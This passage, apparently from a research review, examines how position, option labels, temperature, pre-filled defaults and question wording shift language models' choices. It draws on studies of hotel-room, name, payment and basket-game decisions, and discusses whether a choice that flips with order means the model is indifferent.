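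When a question has no right answer, position is one of many small influences on a model's choice. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between pairs of first names, fictional cities or plain numbers, using both orders and 50 wordings of the question. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the first-listed name 82% of the time. If the names were otherwise tied, that would correspond to a bonus of about 1.5 logits for being listed first. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the first-listed name 52% of the time, and GPT-5 Mini chose the first-listed city 39% of the time.

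The content of the options mattered too. Across five models, the larger number won 70% to 79% of comparisons, and the name more popular among babies born in 2020 won 65% to 75%. Most of the models also favoured names that start with a vowel. Blumer and colleagues fit a model in which each such feature multiplies an option's odds of winning, which is the same as adding a term to its logit. So *d* is rarely zero, even when a person would have no reason to prefer either option. When a model picks between two numbers, for example, the position bonus has to outweigh a mild preference for the larger one.

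This may be why position has little effect on some matters of taste. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), agents picked from 48 songs listed in random order. For most models, the picks were spread almost evenly across the 48 positions, more evenly than human participants' picks.

### Money sooner or later

In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum, from $100,000 to $500,000, in ten years. Most of the 960 prompts also stated a time horizon, from one month to 50 years, by which the choice had to pay off. Each prompt appeared with the two options in both orders.

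The effect of order depended heavily on the horizon. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the small model studied most closely, gave the same answer in both orders on every prompt with a six-month or ten-year horizon. At two years, it always chose whichever option came first. For most model families the instability was greatest at horizons of one to five years, but for the Claude family it peaked at 20 to 50 years.

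By the logic of the task, the choice at these horizons is not close. If the money has to arrive within two years, only the six-month payment arrives in time. If the horizon is 50 years, both payments arrive in time and the later one is at least five times larger, although preferring it depends partly on patience.

A question that is easy in principle can still be a near-tie in the model's scores. A two-year horizon is four times six months and a fifth of ten years, so a model that only compares the horizon with the two payment dates would place it roughly equally far from both. Rios-Sialer and colleagues describe the small Qwen model as polarised by position rather than uncertain, because each order produces an almost fixed answer. But a near-tie plus a sizeable bonus for position would produce the same pattern. Distinguishing the two explanations would require measuring the preference gap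 in logits at each horizon.

The prompts with no horizon come closer to a question of taste. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the later payment every time when it was listed second and 23% of the time when it was listed first. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose it 94% and 17% of the time. Both models mostly picked whichever option was second, while Claude Opus 4.7 chose the later payment at least 92% of the time in either order. Haiku's average of 62% across both orders comes almost entirely from the order, though it could be mistaken for a moderate taste for waiting.

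### The letter or the place?

In many experiments the first option is also labeled "A", so a bias toward the letter and a bias toward the first position produce the same choices. Swapping the contents of the two positions doesn't separate these biases, because "A" still comes first. The experimenter has to vary the letters independently of the positions.

*Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024) reports that Llama 2 seemed to favour the last option when asked whether a text was positive or negative. When the experimenters listed option "B" before option "A", the model switched to the first option, so it had been favouring the letter B rather than the last position. The bias disappeared when they relabelled the answers "P" and "N".

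An earlier paper, *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023), also found that a preference for particular option letters was a primary cause of models' uneven choices on multiple-choice tests. Some bias remained after the experimenters removed the letters. They attributed it to position, and it varied irregularly between models and tasks.

Brucks and Toubia (2025), in *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, separated the two causes most carefully. They showed GPT-4 three sets of items, such as three sets of five countries, and asked whether the second or the third was closer to the first. They had assembled the sets at random, so neither answer should win more often over many trials. For each of 180 triplets they varied five features independently, which made 32 prompts:

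- whether the labels were letters (A, B, C) or symbols (#, %, *)
- the order of the last two labels
- the order of the last two sets
- whether the question asked for the closer set or the farther one
- whether the model had to explain its answer

At a temperature of zero, GPT-4 picked the first of two options 63% of the time. When the options had letters, it picked B over C 74% of the time. The two effects reinforce each other when B comes first and oppose each other when C comes first. For the lettered prompts, the averages imply that GPT-4 picked B about 78% of the time when it came first and 71% when it came second, so the letter mattered far more than the position. In the most biased arrangement, with the labels in alphabetical order and a question about the closer set, it picked B 92% of the time.

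When the options were labelled with symbols, position affected GPT-4's choices more than the labels did, the reverse of the result with letters. GPT-4 chose % over * only 54% of the time, but it picked the first option 73% of the time, up from 54% with letters. Removing a strongly preferred label therefore increased the effect of position. Llama 3.1 also favoured particular labels and the first option, but its label preference was as strong for symbols as for letters.

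More recent work confirms that a position effect can survive without familiar labels. In *When the Judge Acts* (2026), a Qwen model had to choose the best of several images. When the experimenters replaced the letter labels with arbitrary two-character codes, the model still chose the first image 52% of the time, compared with the 28% expected from an even spread. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) studied where models put the correct answer when they write multiple-choice questions. Without letters, the models put it first more often. On legal questions, *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) found a bias that depended mainly on position and less on the label.

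The investment results probably reflect position too. Buchanan and Foster always listed A first, but they report that using randomly selected tokens as labels made no meaningful difference. Changing the labels from "a" and "b" to "x" and "y" also had almost no effect on the small Qwen model in the experiment on earlier and later payments.

### Where the bonus comes from

The preference for certain labels has the best-supported explanation, at least in small models. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) proposed that models favour "A" because English sentences often begin with the word "A". If so, another common opening word should compete with it. When the experimenters used "A" and "I" as labels and shuffled them, small models switched to favouring "I". With letters about equally common in English, the label preference became somewhat less frequent, but the effect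 of position grew.

Examples in the prompt are also known to influence the choice. Li and colleagues found that adding five solved questions before the real one raised the gap between the best and worst slots from 15.3 to 56.9 percentage points for Qwen3-1.7B, and from 1.6 to 10.1 for DeepSeek-V3.2. They suggest that the correct answers in the examples may have been spread unevenly across the letters. An agent whose prompt contains a few past bookings could pick up a similar bias from them.

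The architectural explanation is more speculative. Language models use *attention*, a mechanism that lets each token draw information from other tokens. In the usual design, a token can draw only on earlier tokens, so the early parts of a prompt feed into everything that follows. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) shows mathematically that this biases attention towards early text as information passes through successive layers. The way models encode distance between tokens favours recent text instead. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) lists experiments that found both tendencies, which together put the middle of a long text at a disadvantage.

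These results are weak evidence about how a model chooses between two hotel rooms. Drawing more information from the first room's description could hurt that room's chances as easily as help them, since the description might mention street noise. A general bias toward one position also doesn't explain why the favoured position changes between tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 favours the first of two names but the second of two payments, although its architecture is the same in both tasks. Architecture may make models sensitive to order while training and the task determine which position benefits.

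Training on feedback could be one source of such habits. Developers often train a *reward model* to predict which answers people will prefer, then use its scores to train the language model. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found position bias in strong reward models and argues that they can pass it on. This is plausible, but finding the bias in a reward model doesn't show that the language model got it from the reward model. Training can also remove the bias, at least in a narrow setting. After Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 (8B) to follow a set attitude to risk and to ignore position, it split its probability almost evenly between identical portfolios.

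People sometimes treat an ordering as advice, and a model might do the same if the texts it learned from tend to put the best item first. Brucks and Toubia tested this by telling GPT-4 that they had randomised the order and labels, which should give it no reason to treat either as meaningful. It picked the first option 64% of the time, compared with 65% when they said they had chosen the order. Llama 3.1 favoured the second option in both cases. Neither model appeared to treat the order as advice, although one sentence in a prompt may be too little to undo a habit from training. Brucks and Toubia say they do not know why any single feature of the prompt has its effect.

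## Does a choice that flips with order show indifference?

Suppose an agent is choosing between a river room and a courtyard room, and it books whichever the site lists first. A position bonus explains the bookings, but we still can't tell whether the model preferred one of the rooms. It may have had no preference, so the order broke a tie. Or it may have slightly preferred the river room, but the order overrode that preference whenever the courtyard room came first.

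### "Always A" as a sign of indifference

Mazeika and colleagues argue that a choice that flips with order shows indifference. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes gave the same letter when the options were swapped. GPT-4o's unsure choices mostly leaned towards "A", and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's towards "B". In their view, a model with no preference still has to answer, so it settles on a placeholder letter. They call this a learned strategy for representing indifference.

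Their main evidence comes from fitting utility models, which give each outcome a score and predict choices from the scores. If a language model answers "A" whichever way a pair is ordered, averaging over both orders counts that pair as a 50–50 result. Across many language models, utility models that used these averages predicted held-out choices markedly better than those that did not.

In the paper's example, GPT-4o had to choose between receiving $3,000 and receiving a car, and it answered "A" in both orders. It took the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000, and the car in both orders when the sum was $1,000. Its choices therefore depended on the sum offered, and of the three sums, position decided the choice only at $3,000.

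The example is good evidence that a position effect can coexist with real preferences. The better fit is weaker evidence that "A" expresses indifference, because averaging over orders cancels a bias towards one slot whatever its cause. Predictions should therefore improve even if the bias is just a habit.

Averaging over the two orders can also hide a preference. Suppose a model prefers the river room by 0.2 logits, and being listed first adds 7 logits, about the gap that Qwen 3 (14B) showed between two identical portfolios. At a temperature of 1, the model picks the river room 99.9% of the time when it is listed first and 0.1% of the time when it is listed second. The average is 50.02%, which looks like perfect indifference.

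*OSCAR* (2026) derives how much a preference seems to shrink when an analysis leaves out position. For options of nearly equal quality, the estimated preference is the actual preference multiplied by 1 − D². If the position bonus is constant, D is the first slot's share of choices minus the second slot's when the options are equally good. If the first slot wins 95% of such choices, D is 0.9 and the multiplier is 0.19, so the analysis misses about four fifths of the preference.

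*When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) reports this problem with a Claude Opus model. On eight questions of taste, such as which café name or melody is better, the model's choices were close to evenly split when averaged over both orders. The paper concludes that this could reflect either indifference or a model that consistently picks the option in the same position.

### Flips that override a preference

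Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025), in *Fragile Preferences*, argue that some flips overturn a real preference. They use temperature to find out which ones. Let P₀ be the share of answers that go to an option at a temperature of 0, with each order used equally often, and let P₁ be the same share at a temperature of 1. Then:

- The preference for an option is *robust* if P₀ ≈ 1 and P₁ > 0.5.
- The preference is *fragile* if P₀ ≈ 0.5 and P₁ > 0.5.
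- The model is *indifferent* if P₀ ≈ 0.5 and P₁ = 0.5.

At a temperature of 0, a model that always picks the same slot chooses each option exactly half the time across both orders, whatever its preferences. Some randomness lets a weaker influence affect the answers too. In the paper's worked example, applied to the hotel, the courtyard room is worth 5, the river room is worth 5.1, and whichever is listed first gets a bonus of 0.2.

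1. At a temperature of 0 with the courtyard first, the totals are 5.2 and 5.1, so the model books the courtyard.
2. With the river first, the totals are 5.3 and 5, so it books the river. The choice has flipped with the order.
3. At a temperature of 1, add a random amount between −0.4 and 0.4 to the first-listed room, with every value equally likely.
4. With the courtyard first, it wins if the random amount is above −0.1. That is 0.5 of a range 0.8 wide, a probability of 0.625.
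5. With the river first, it wins if the random amount is above −0.3, a probability of 0.875.

Across both orders, the river room gets 62.5% of the bookings. The model preferred it throughout, but at a temperature of 0 it still booked the worse room in one of the two orders.

Yin and colleagues looked for such cases in three small models from 2024: GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B. They asked which of two paint colours was better for a child's room, using one pair at each of four levels of quality, from ideal to harsh. At a temperature of 0, every model chose the option in the same position at least 98% of the time on every pair. At a temperature of 1, with 600 answers per pair, one colour was chosen significantly more often than the other in eight of the twelve tests.

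Chance alone would produce about one significant result in twelve tests, so most of the eight significant results are probably real. The hidden preferences were mostly small. GPT-4o-mini's preferred colours got at most 56% of the answers. The largest gap was in Llama 3 8B, which picked hot pink over burgundy 65% of the time. When the models chose between pairs of résumés instead of colours, five of twelve tests showed a preference, none of them in Claude 3 Haiku.

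We can't estimate from these figures how often an ordinary flip hides a preference, because Yin and colleagues selected pairs in which neither option won consistently. They found similar position effects in a larger model, Claude 4 Sonnet, but report the test for hidden preferences only for the three small models.

The direction of the effect is also a problem for the placeholder account. The models tended to take the first of two good options and the second of two poor ones. At a temperature of 1, GPT-4o-mini took the first colour 98% of the time for the ideal pair and 21% of the time for the harsh pair. For Claude 4 Sonnet, the figures were 91% and 2%. If the models use a letter or slot to mean "no preference", they must use a different one for good options than for poor ones. A model could have learned such a convention, but an observer who expected "always first" to mean indifference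 would misread half of the cases.

### What temperature can reveal

For most purposes, temperature makes little difference to a model's measured values. Mazeika and colleagues tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and average utilities at different temperatures correlated above 0.99. But those averages cover many outcomes with clear winners, and temperature matters most for near-ties.

It is a crude test even there. With 600 answers close to an even split, the margin of error is about four percentage points, so a model that favoured one colour 52% of the time would usually pass as indifferent. The definition of indifference requires a share of exactly 0.5, which no finite sample can confirm. A large enough bonus also hides the preference at a temperature of 1, as in the seven-logit example. Logits, when available, are a better measure because they give the preference directly.

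Sampling at a higher temperature doesn't remove the bias either. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) studied six *judge models*, language models that grade other models' answers, as they picked scores from a written scale. Their position bias was about equally strong at every temperature from 0 to 1. For one of the six, Qwen3.5-9B, averaging several sampled scores brought the results closer to human ratings. The paper attributes this to finer distinctions that are lost at a temperature of 0, not to less bias.

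### Ties that the measurement creates

Judge models are useful for this question because one answer in a pair is often better, so researchers can check whether a tie concealed a correct judgement. In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) asked judges to vote four times on each pair of answers, with two wordings, each in both orders. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 raised Qwen3.6-27B's share of two-two ties from 19% to 39%. The share rose by 37 percentage points on pairs where Qwen had leaned only slightly either way, and by less than one point where it had clearly favoured the right answer.

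Almost all of these ties came from position. At a temperature of 0, Qwen tied 929 times across five datasets, and in 905 of those ties all four votes went to whichever answer came first. The finding may not generalise, since Feng and colleagues counted these cases after the fact and for only one model. When they also lowered the temperature of Gemma 4 31B, its ties rose only from 7% to 8%.

They use a simple model to show how a judge can lean towards the right answer and still tie. Suppose the judge votes for the right answer 60% of the time on average. If order has no effect, four independent votes produce a tie 35% of the time and a majority for the right answer 48% of the time. Now suppose the judge votes twice in each order, choosing the right answer every time in one order and 20% of the time in the other. The average is still 60%, but the four votes now tie 64% of the time and produce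 a majority for the right answer 36% of the time. Someone who read those ties as indifference would miss the judge's lean towards the right answer.

A coarse scale can also create ties. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored answers one at a time from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 values. The two scores tied in 59.8% of 7,000 answer pairs. When GPT-5 saw both answers together and could pick either one or call a tie, it called a tie 3.9% of the time.

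In 3,662 pairs, the scores had tied although the reference labels favoured one answer. Direct comparison produced a verdict in 97.9% of these pairs and was right 78.5% of the time. Accuracy rose from 66.3% where the answers differed slightly in quality to 94.1% where they differed a lot. GPT-5 could therefore often tell which answer was better even when the scores were equal. However, this result concerns quality against a reference, and a direct comparison of two hotel rooms might produce equally confident verdicts even if the model had no preference.

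If the placeholder account is right and models favour a slot only because they can't declare a tie, the bias should disappear when they can. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) let judges rate either response as much better or slightly better, or declare a tie. A DeepSeek model declared a tie in 95.8% of comparisons between an answer and itself, so it could use that option, but it still had a small bias towards the second slot when the answers differed. At least in that model, the lack of a tie option evidently doesn't explain every position effect.

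### The car at many prices

GPT-4o presumably prefers more money to less. If so, there is only one sum at which it can be exactly indifferent between the money and the car. If that sum is $3,000, it should prefer the money at $3,100 and stop answering "A" in both orders. The three published prices do not show whether it does. The range of prices at which it always answers "A" could be very narrow, or could cover nearly everything between $1,000 and $10,000. If the range is wide, GPT-4o would fail the small-improvement test for indifference, because adding several hundred dollars would not settle its choice.

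A position bonus that outweighs a weak preference would make the choice flip with order across a wide band of sums. Mazeika and colleagues find that a model's utility for a quantity of some good often grows with the logarithm of the quantity. If GPT-4o's preference for the money over the car, in logits, is 2 × ln(sum / $3,000), and first place adds one logit, then at a temperature of 0 the model takes whichever option comes first at every sum from about $1,820 to $4,950. This fits all three published results, although the model is indifferent only at $3,000. At $4,000 it prefers the money by almost 0.6 logits, yet it takes the car whenever the car comes first.

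Incomparability would also produce a wide band. A model that had learned to value both cash and the freedom of owning a car, but not how much cash that freedom is worth, might not choose consistently between them unless the sum was very large or very small.

A finer grid could help separate these explanations. One could raise the sum from $1,000 to $10,000 in steps of $250, ask in both orders at each step, and use the logits to calculate both the preference for the money and the position bonus.

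| Explanation | Preference for the money as the sum rises | Position bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Weak preference outweighed by position | Rises steadily and crosses zero at one price | Similar at every price |
| Learned placeholder for indifference | Crosses zero at one price | Much larger near that price |
| Incomparability | Stays near zero over a wide range | May be similar throughout, or larger within that range |

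The explanation may differ between models. Qwen 3 (14B) fits the second row because it has an unusually large gap on identical portfolios, while other models may have a steady bias. A flat stretch might also mean that the model doesn't distinguish between $3,000 and $3,250. Asking it to choose between those two sums would test this.

When a model's logits aren't available, graded verdicts could serve as a rougher substitute. *The Format is the Filter* converts them into numbers from +2, when the first response is much better, to −2, when the second is. As with logits, the preference is half the difference between the verdicts in the two orders, and the bias is half their sum. If the money is "much better" when it comes first and ties with the car when it comes second, the verdicts are +2 and 0, so the preference and the bias are both 1.

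Existing experiments already use parts of this design. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) compares each step of a graded series of outcomes with the same fixed alternative, with and without reasoning. Mazeika and colleagues offered models a choice between $1,000 now and a larger or smaller sum later, then fitted a smooth curve to find the later sum that a model valued as much as $1,000 now. That method assumes there is only one such sum. If a model answered by position across a wide range of sums, the curve would still cross 50% at a single point, which could look like a precise valuation.

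Orderly results like those in the car example may not be typical either. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) tested seven leading models from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families on trade-offs designed for AI systems. Only 8.3% of the 48 combinations of model and trade-off type showed meaningfully coherent preferences, and 54.2% showed no detectable structure. In such cases, a price grid might give a jagged line that fits none of the rows.

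### Several rankings behind one answer

An even split can also come from two firm rankings that disagree, a case the table leaves out because all three rows assume that the model has at most one ranking of the options. Suppose the car is worth $2,000 under one ranking and $8,000 under another, and each ranking determines half of the model's answers. Offered $5,000 or the car, the model takes the money half the time, though it is not indifferent under either ranking. Adding $100 to the offer doesn't change the split, so the model's choices resemble incomparability.

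*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* gives evidence of such mixtures. It tests for choices that no single ranking with independent random noise could produce. In one example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. Position can't explain the overall pattern, because the inconsistencies remained significant when the analysis used only one wording and one order at a time.

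The number of rankings varied by model and subject. For Gemma 4 31B, one ranking was enough for the moral dilemmas, but the jokes needed about three. For GPT-OSS 20B, the moral dilemmas needed nearly four. But the same method also finds several rankings of facts. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver 41st among 50 American cities by population in its main ranking and third in two others. The paper acknowledges that other kinds of noise shared between related comparisons could look like multiple rankings, and that it has no independent check that the rankings exist inside the models.

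A mixture of two firm rankings would not by itself produce GPT-4o's answers at $3,000. If the model alternated between the rankings, it would answer "A" about half the time when asked the question repeatedly in the same order. Consistently answering "A" in both orders requires a position effect. Perhaps the rankings nearly cancel out in the logits, so the position bonus determines the answer. Repeating the question in each order would therefore distinguish a model that alternates between rankings from one that always picks the same slot.

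### Declining to compare

Forcing a model to choose can also produce a ranking when the model would have preferred not to answer. *Do LLMs Have Stable Preferences?*, a study published on a forum in 2026, asked GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 which of two tasks they wanted to do. The twelve tasks ranged from writing a poem to planning a nuclear disaster, and included doing nothing as the zero point. Each model answered either in its own words or in a fixed format that required it to pick a task.

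Both models rated the same tasks above zero and the same tasks below zero in both formats, which suggests that their broad likes and dislikes are fairly stable. But the sizes of the ratings sometimes changed substantially with the format. When free to answer in their own words, both models often refused to choose between two tasks they disliked. Claude Haiku 4.5 once said that it had no "hidden preferences between bad options".

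Such a refusal is different from indifference, because a model may reject both tasks without regarding them as equally bad. A forced format would make it pick one anyway. If that pick followed the order of the tasks, the placeholder account would count it as a 50–50 preference between two tasks the model had declined to compare. *Mind the Gap* (2026) avoids some of this ambiguity by adding "Equal" and "Depends" to the possible answers, so a model can distinguish a tie from a choice that needs more context.

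### What an order-swap test can establish

In an *order-swap test*, researchers ask a model the same question with the options in each order and compare the answers. If a nearly deterministic model picks the same position both times, this shows that the presentation determined its answer. Unless the researchers also change the labels, the cause could be either the position or the letter attached to it.

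Under the bonus model, a flip at a temperature of 0 shows only that the preference is smaller than the position bonus, so the test measures a preference relative to the AI model's own bias. With the bonuses from the investment experiment, Llama 3.1 (8B) would usually choose by position even when one portfolio returned one percentage point more, while Gemma 4 would usually choose the portfolio with the higher return. This would be true even if both models preferred the higher return, so a higher flip rate is not evidence of more indifference.

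The size of the position bias still varies widely among recent models. *BayesJudge* (2026) compared three judges on pairs of summaries. It estimated almost no position effect for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and a strong bias towards the second slot for Claude Haiku 4.5. Swapping the order changed Claude Haiku 4.5's preferred summary in 908 comparisons. In 794 of these, the model chose the second slot both times, and in only one did it choose the first slot both times.

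If a model's choice flips with order at a temperature of 0, any preference it has between the options must be weaker than the bonus an option gets from its position. The flip therefore also limits how much the model could have lost by its own standards. To find out whether the model had any preference at all, researchers need to measure the logits or sample many answers at a higher temperature. To distinguish indifference from incomparability, they also need to test how the model chooses as one option gradually improves.

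A choice that stays the same when the order is swapped may still depend on something else, such as the prompt's wording. When Feng and colleagues lowered Qwen's temperature to 0, repeated answers to the same prompt became more consistent, but differences between wordings grew nearly fivefold on their measure. An agent could book the river room in both orders under one wording and the courtyard room in both orders under another.

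The test also measures only the model's preference. A model can be indifferent between a courtyard room and a river room even when the user sleeps badly and cares which one they get.

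## How far do pre-filled defaults and question wording move AI agents?

Swapping the order of two hotel rooms changes nothing about either room, so an ideal agent would ignore the order. The effect of a pre-filled value is harder to judge, because an agent may reasonably treat the value as information. Experiments on defaults therefore need to establish both how often agents keep the default and whether keeping it was a mistake.

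### The basket game

Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025), in *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, gave language models a game that Callaway, Hardy and Griffiths had designed for people. The player sees a table with a column for each basket and a row for each type of prize. The table shows how much each type of prize is worth but hides how many of each type a basket contains. The player can reveal as many of these numbers as they like before picking a basket. Their score is the total value of the prizes in that basket, minus two points for each number revealed.

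In half of the games, the player must first accept or decline a default basket. If they decline, the game continues as usual. The default is whichever basket contains the most prizes, regardless of what the prizes are worth. Suppose prize A is worth 20 points and prize B is worth 10. Basket 1 contains four As and seven Bs, while basket 2 contains six As and four Bs. Basket 1 is the default because it has 11 prizes and basket 2 has 10, even though basket 1 is worth 150 points and basket 2 is worth 160.

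People chose the basket with the most prizes 51% of the time when the game did not offer it as a default, and 88% of the time when it did. Without the default, most of the eight models chose that basket at close to the human rate. With the default, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and o3-mini chose it almost every time, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate rose from 33% to 99%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro chose it about 90% of the time, which was not significantly different from the human rate. Asking the models to think step by step or showing them examples of human play did not remove the effect.

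Some models had little information to weigh against the default, because they uncovered little about the baskets even when there was no default. GPT-3.5 Turbo usually picked a basket without uncovering anything. But GPT-4o mini often uncovered whole rows or columns, at a high cost, and was still more likely to choose a basket when the game made it the default.

### Was accepting the default a mistake?

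The player has to accept or decline before revealing any numbers, so they can't know which basket is best. The only clue is the value of the prizes. If all the prizes are worth about the same, the basket with the most prizes is probably the best.

People accepted the default about equally often whether or not it was the best basket. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's acceptance rate also differed little between the two cases, though it was lower than people's. Most of the other models accepted the default far more often than people did, even when another basket was better. Gemini 1.5 Pro always declined the default unless it had seen examples of human play, but declining did not stop it from choosing the same basket later.

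Accepting every default was a good policy on average in this game, because the default was usually a good basket and accepting it avoided the penalty for looking. Without a default, people scored 161 points and GPT-4o mini scored 143, below the 150 that a random choice earns. With a default, people scored 175, while GPT-4o mini and three other models scored almost 180. The best possible strategy earns about 184. The results show that defaults strongly affect these models, but not that the models lost points as a result. The same habit could hurt the player if whoever set the default had different aims.

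The published version, *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2026), covers 14 models and includes a test in which the cue was less useful. In some games, the experimenters suggested a random basket, either before the player had chosen or after a provisional choice. The timing didn't affect how good the basket was. People took early suggestions 35% of the time, and eight models took them significantly more often. When the suggestion came after a provisional choice, people took it 25% of the time and many models took it 42% to 77% of the time. But o3-mini, which had taken early suggestions more often than people did, took late ones only 7% of the time.

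In games with suggestions, people scored 171 to 174 points and most models scored 137 to 166. The suggestions probably don't explain the whole gap, because several of these models also scored well below people in games without suggestions. Taking a suggestion also had some basis, since the game revealed one of the suggested basket's high numbers for free.

### Newer models and more reasoning

People chose the default basket 88% of the time, and Cherep and colleagues found no significant difference from that rate for five newer models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, o3 and GPT-5). The smaller GPT-5 mini chose the default basket 99% of the time.

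GPT-5 chose the default basket less often when it reasoned more. At its minimal reasoning setting, it chose the default 99% of the time. At the medium setting, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all chose it less often than people did. This shows that the models could resist the default, but doing so was not necessarily wise, since accepting it brought good rewards.

GPT-5 also cost nearly 30 times as much to run at the low reasoning setting as at the minimal one, and about 100 times as much at the medium setting. Gemini 2.5 Pro cost about three times as much with a default as without one, perhaps because it reasoned more about whether to accept. A deployer (the company that builds a model into a product) who turns reasoning down to save money may therefore get an agent that keeps more defaults.

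### One default in four wordings

Small changes in the wording used to present a default can have a large effect. In *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026) varied one sentence next to a pre-filled number. They tested four GPT-5 models, Llama 3.3 (70B), Gemma 4 (31B) and Qwen 3.5 (9B) in two games. Each model made a single choice as one of four players, without knowing what the other three would do.

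In the extraction game, each player takes between 0 and 30 tokens from a shared resource. If the group takes X tokens in total, it earns 2.3X − 0.025X², and each player's share of the earnings is proportional to what they took. The group earns the most when everyone takes about 11.5 tokens. The Nash equilibrium is for everyone to take 18.4, because nobody can then earn more by changing only their own choice. If everyone takes more than 23, the group loses money.

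In the contribution game, each of four players has 50 units of money and contributes between 0 and 30. The group's target is 60, or 15 each if split equally. If the contributions reach the target, all players keep everything in their accounts. If they fall short, everyone loses 90%.

The experimenters added a line giving the player's number for the round, followed by one of four sentences. They measured its effect by *net pull*, the probability that the default adds to its own number:

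net pull(d) = P(model answers d when d is the default) − P(model answers d with no default)

Net pull is the change in the probability that a model gives a particular answer when that answer is pre-filled. If a model answers 18 with a probability of 0.10 when no number is filled in and 0.80 when 18 is pre-filled, the net pull is 0.70. A net pull of 0 means the default did not change the probability, and a negative one means the default lowered it. Montero-Porras and colleagues calculated these probabilities from the models' token scores instead of asking each question hundreds of times. Net pull counts only exact matches, so a move from 10 to 25 does not count when the default is 26. A second measure, which also counts moves toward the default, mostly agreed with net pull.

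The table shows the average net pull across models and defaults, with 26 as an example of the number filled in.

| Sentence after the pre-filled number | Extraction | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| "This value is pre-selected for you; you can change it if you want." | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| "The value 26 has been pre-filled; you may keep it or choose another." | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| "A value of 26 is shown by default; select whatever number you prefer." | 0.42 | 0.15 |
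| "The system suggests 26; choose your preferred number." | 0.70 | 0.32 |

The sentence inviting the model to select whatever number it prefers had the lowest average in both games. The other differences were less consistent. Compared with the first sentence, presenting the number as the system's suggestion raised the net pull in the extraction game but lowered it in the contribution game. If models simply followed defaults as advice, an explicit suggestion should have had more effect in both games.

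### The default that no benchmark recommends

One of the extraction defaults was 26 tokens, which is neither the best choice for the group nor the equilibrium. Montero-Porras and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they argue that a model can have no reason to answer 26 except that it is the default. A player who expects the other three to take 40 tokens between them would earn the most by taking exactly 26. That expectation is plausible, since people who played this game without a default took about 14 each in the first round. But this reason applies equally under all four wordings, so it can't explain why the same model's answers differ between them.

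The next table shows the probability that each model answered 26 when 26 was the default, without subtracting the probability that it answered 26 when there was no default. A dash marks a result that the experimenters excluded.

| Model | "Pre-selected" | "Pre-filled" | "Shown by default" | "System suggests" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
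| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.90 | 0.99 | – | – |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.33 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 3.5 (9B) | 0.27 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

GPT-5.4 went from 0.27 to 0.88 when the wording changed from "pre-selected" to "pre-filled", although both wordings allowed the player to choose another number. Telling models to select whatever they preferred did not help all of them. GPT-5.4 was more likely to answer 26 with that instruction than when told that the value was pre-selected.

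The figures from Montero-Porras and colleagues don't clearly support their conclusion that wording matters more than the choice of model. In the extraction game, the net pull averaged over the four wordings ranges from 0.32 for Llama 3.3 to 0.77 for GPT-5.4 mini and Gemma 4, a wider gap than the one between the weakest wording (0.42) and the strongest (0.70). In the contribution game, Gemma 4 ignored the default under every wording.

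A model's response also depended on the game. With the "pre-selected" sentence, GPT-5.4 had an average net pull of 0.63 in the extraction game and 0.04 in the contribution game. Llama 3.3's averages were 0.35 and 0.97, respectively. A test with one task and one wording would therefore be weak evidence of how an agent treats defaults in general.

The models were more sensitive than people to the low default but less sensitive to the high one. In the first round of an earlier experiment with the extraction game, people took an average of 14.4 tokens with no default, 12.9 with a default of 11, and 19.8 with a default of 23. The default of 11 therefore lowered people's average by 1.5 tokens, compared with 5.5 for the models, and the default of 23 raised it by 5.4 tokens, compared with 3.3 for the models.

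### Do defaults fill the gaps left by weak preferences?

If defaults work like the position bonus, they should matter most when a model has little reason to prefer one answer over another. Two of the results seem relevant to this.

In both games, the net pull was smaller when the models could answer only 0, 15 or 30 than when they had all 31 options. This fits the idea that defaults have more influence when preferences are weak. A model could have a clear reason to take 15 tokens rather than 30 but hardly any reason to take 18 rather than 17, so a default could settle the exact number.

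However, net pull can also rise further when there are more options. If a model spreads its probability evenly over three options, each starts at 0.33, so net pull can't exceed 0.67. With 31 options, each starts at about 0.03, and the limit is 0.97. A model that always followed the default would therefore have a lower net pull with three options than with 31, even if its preferences were equally weak in both cases.

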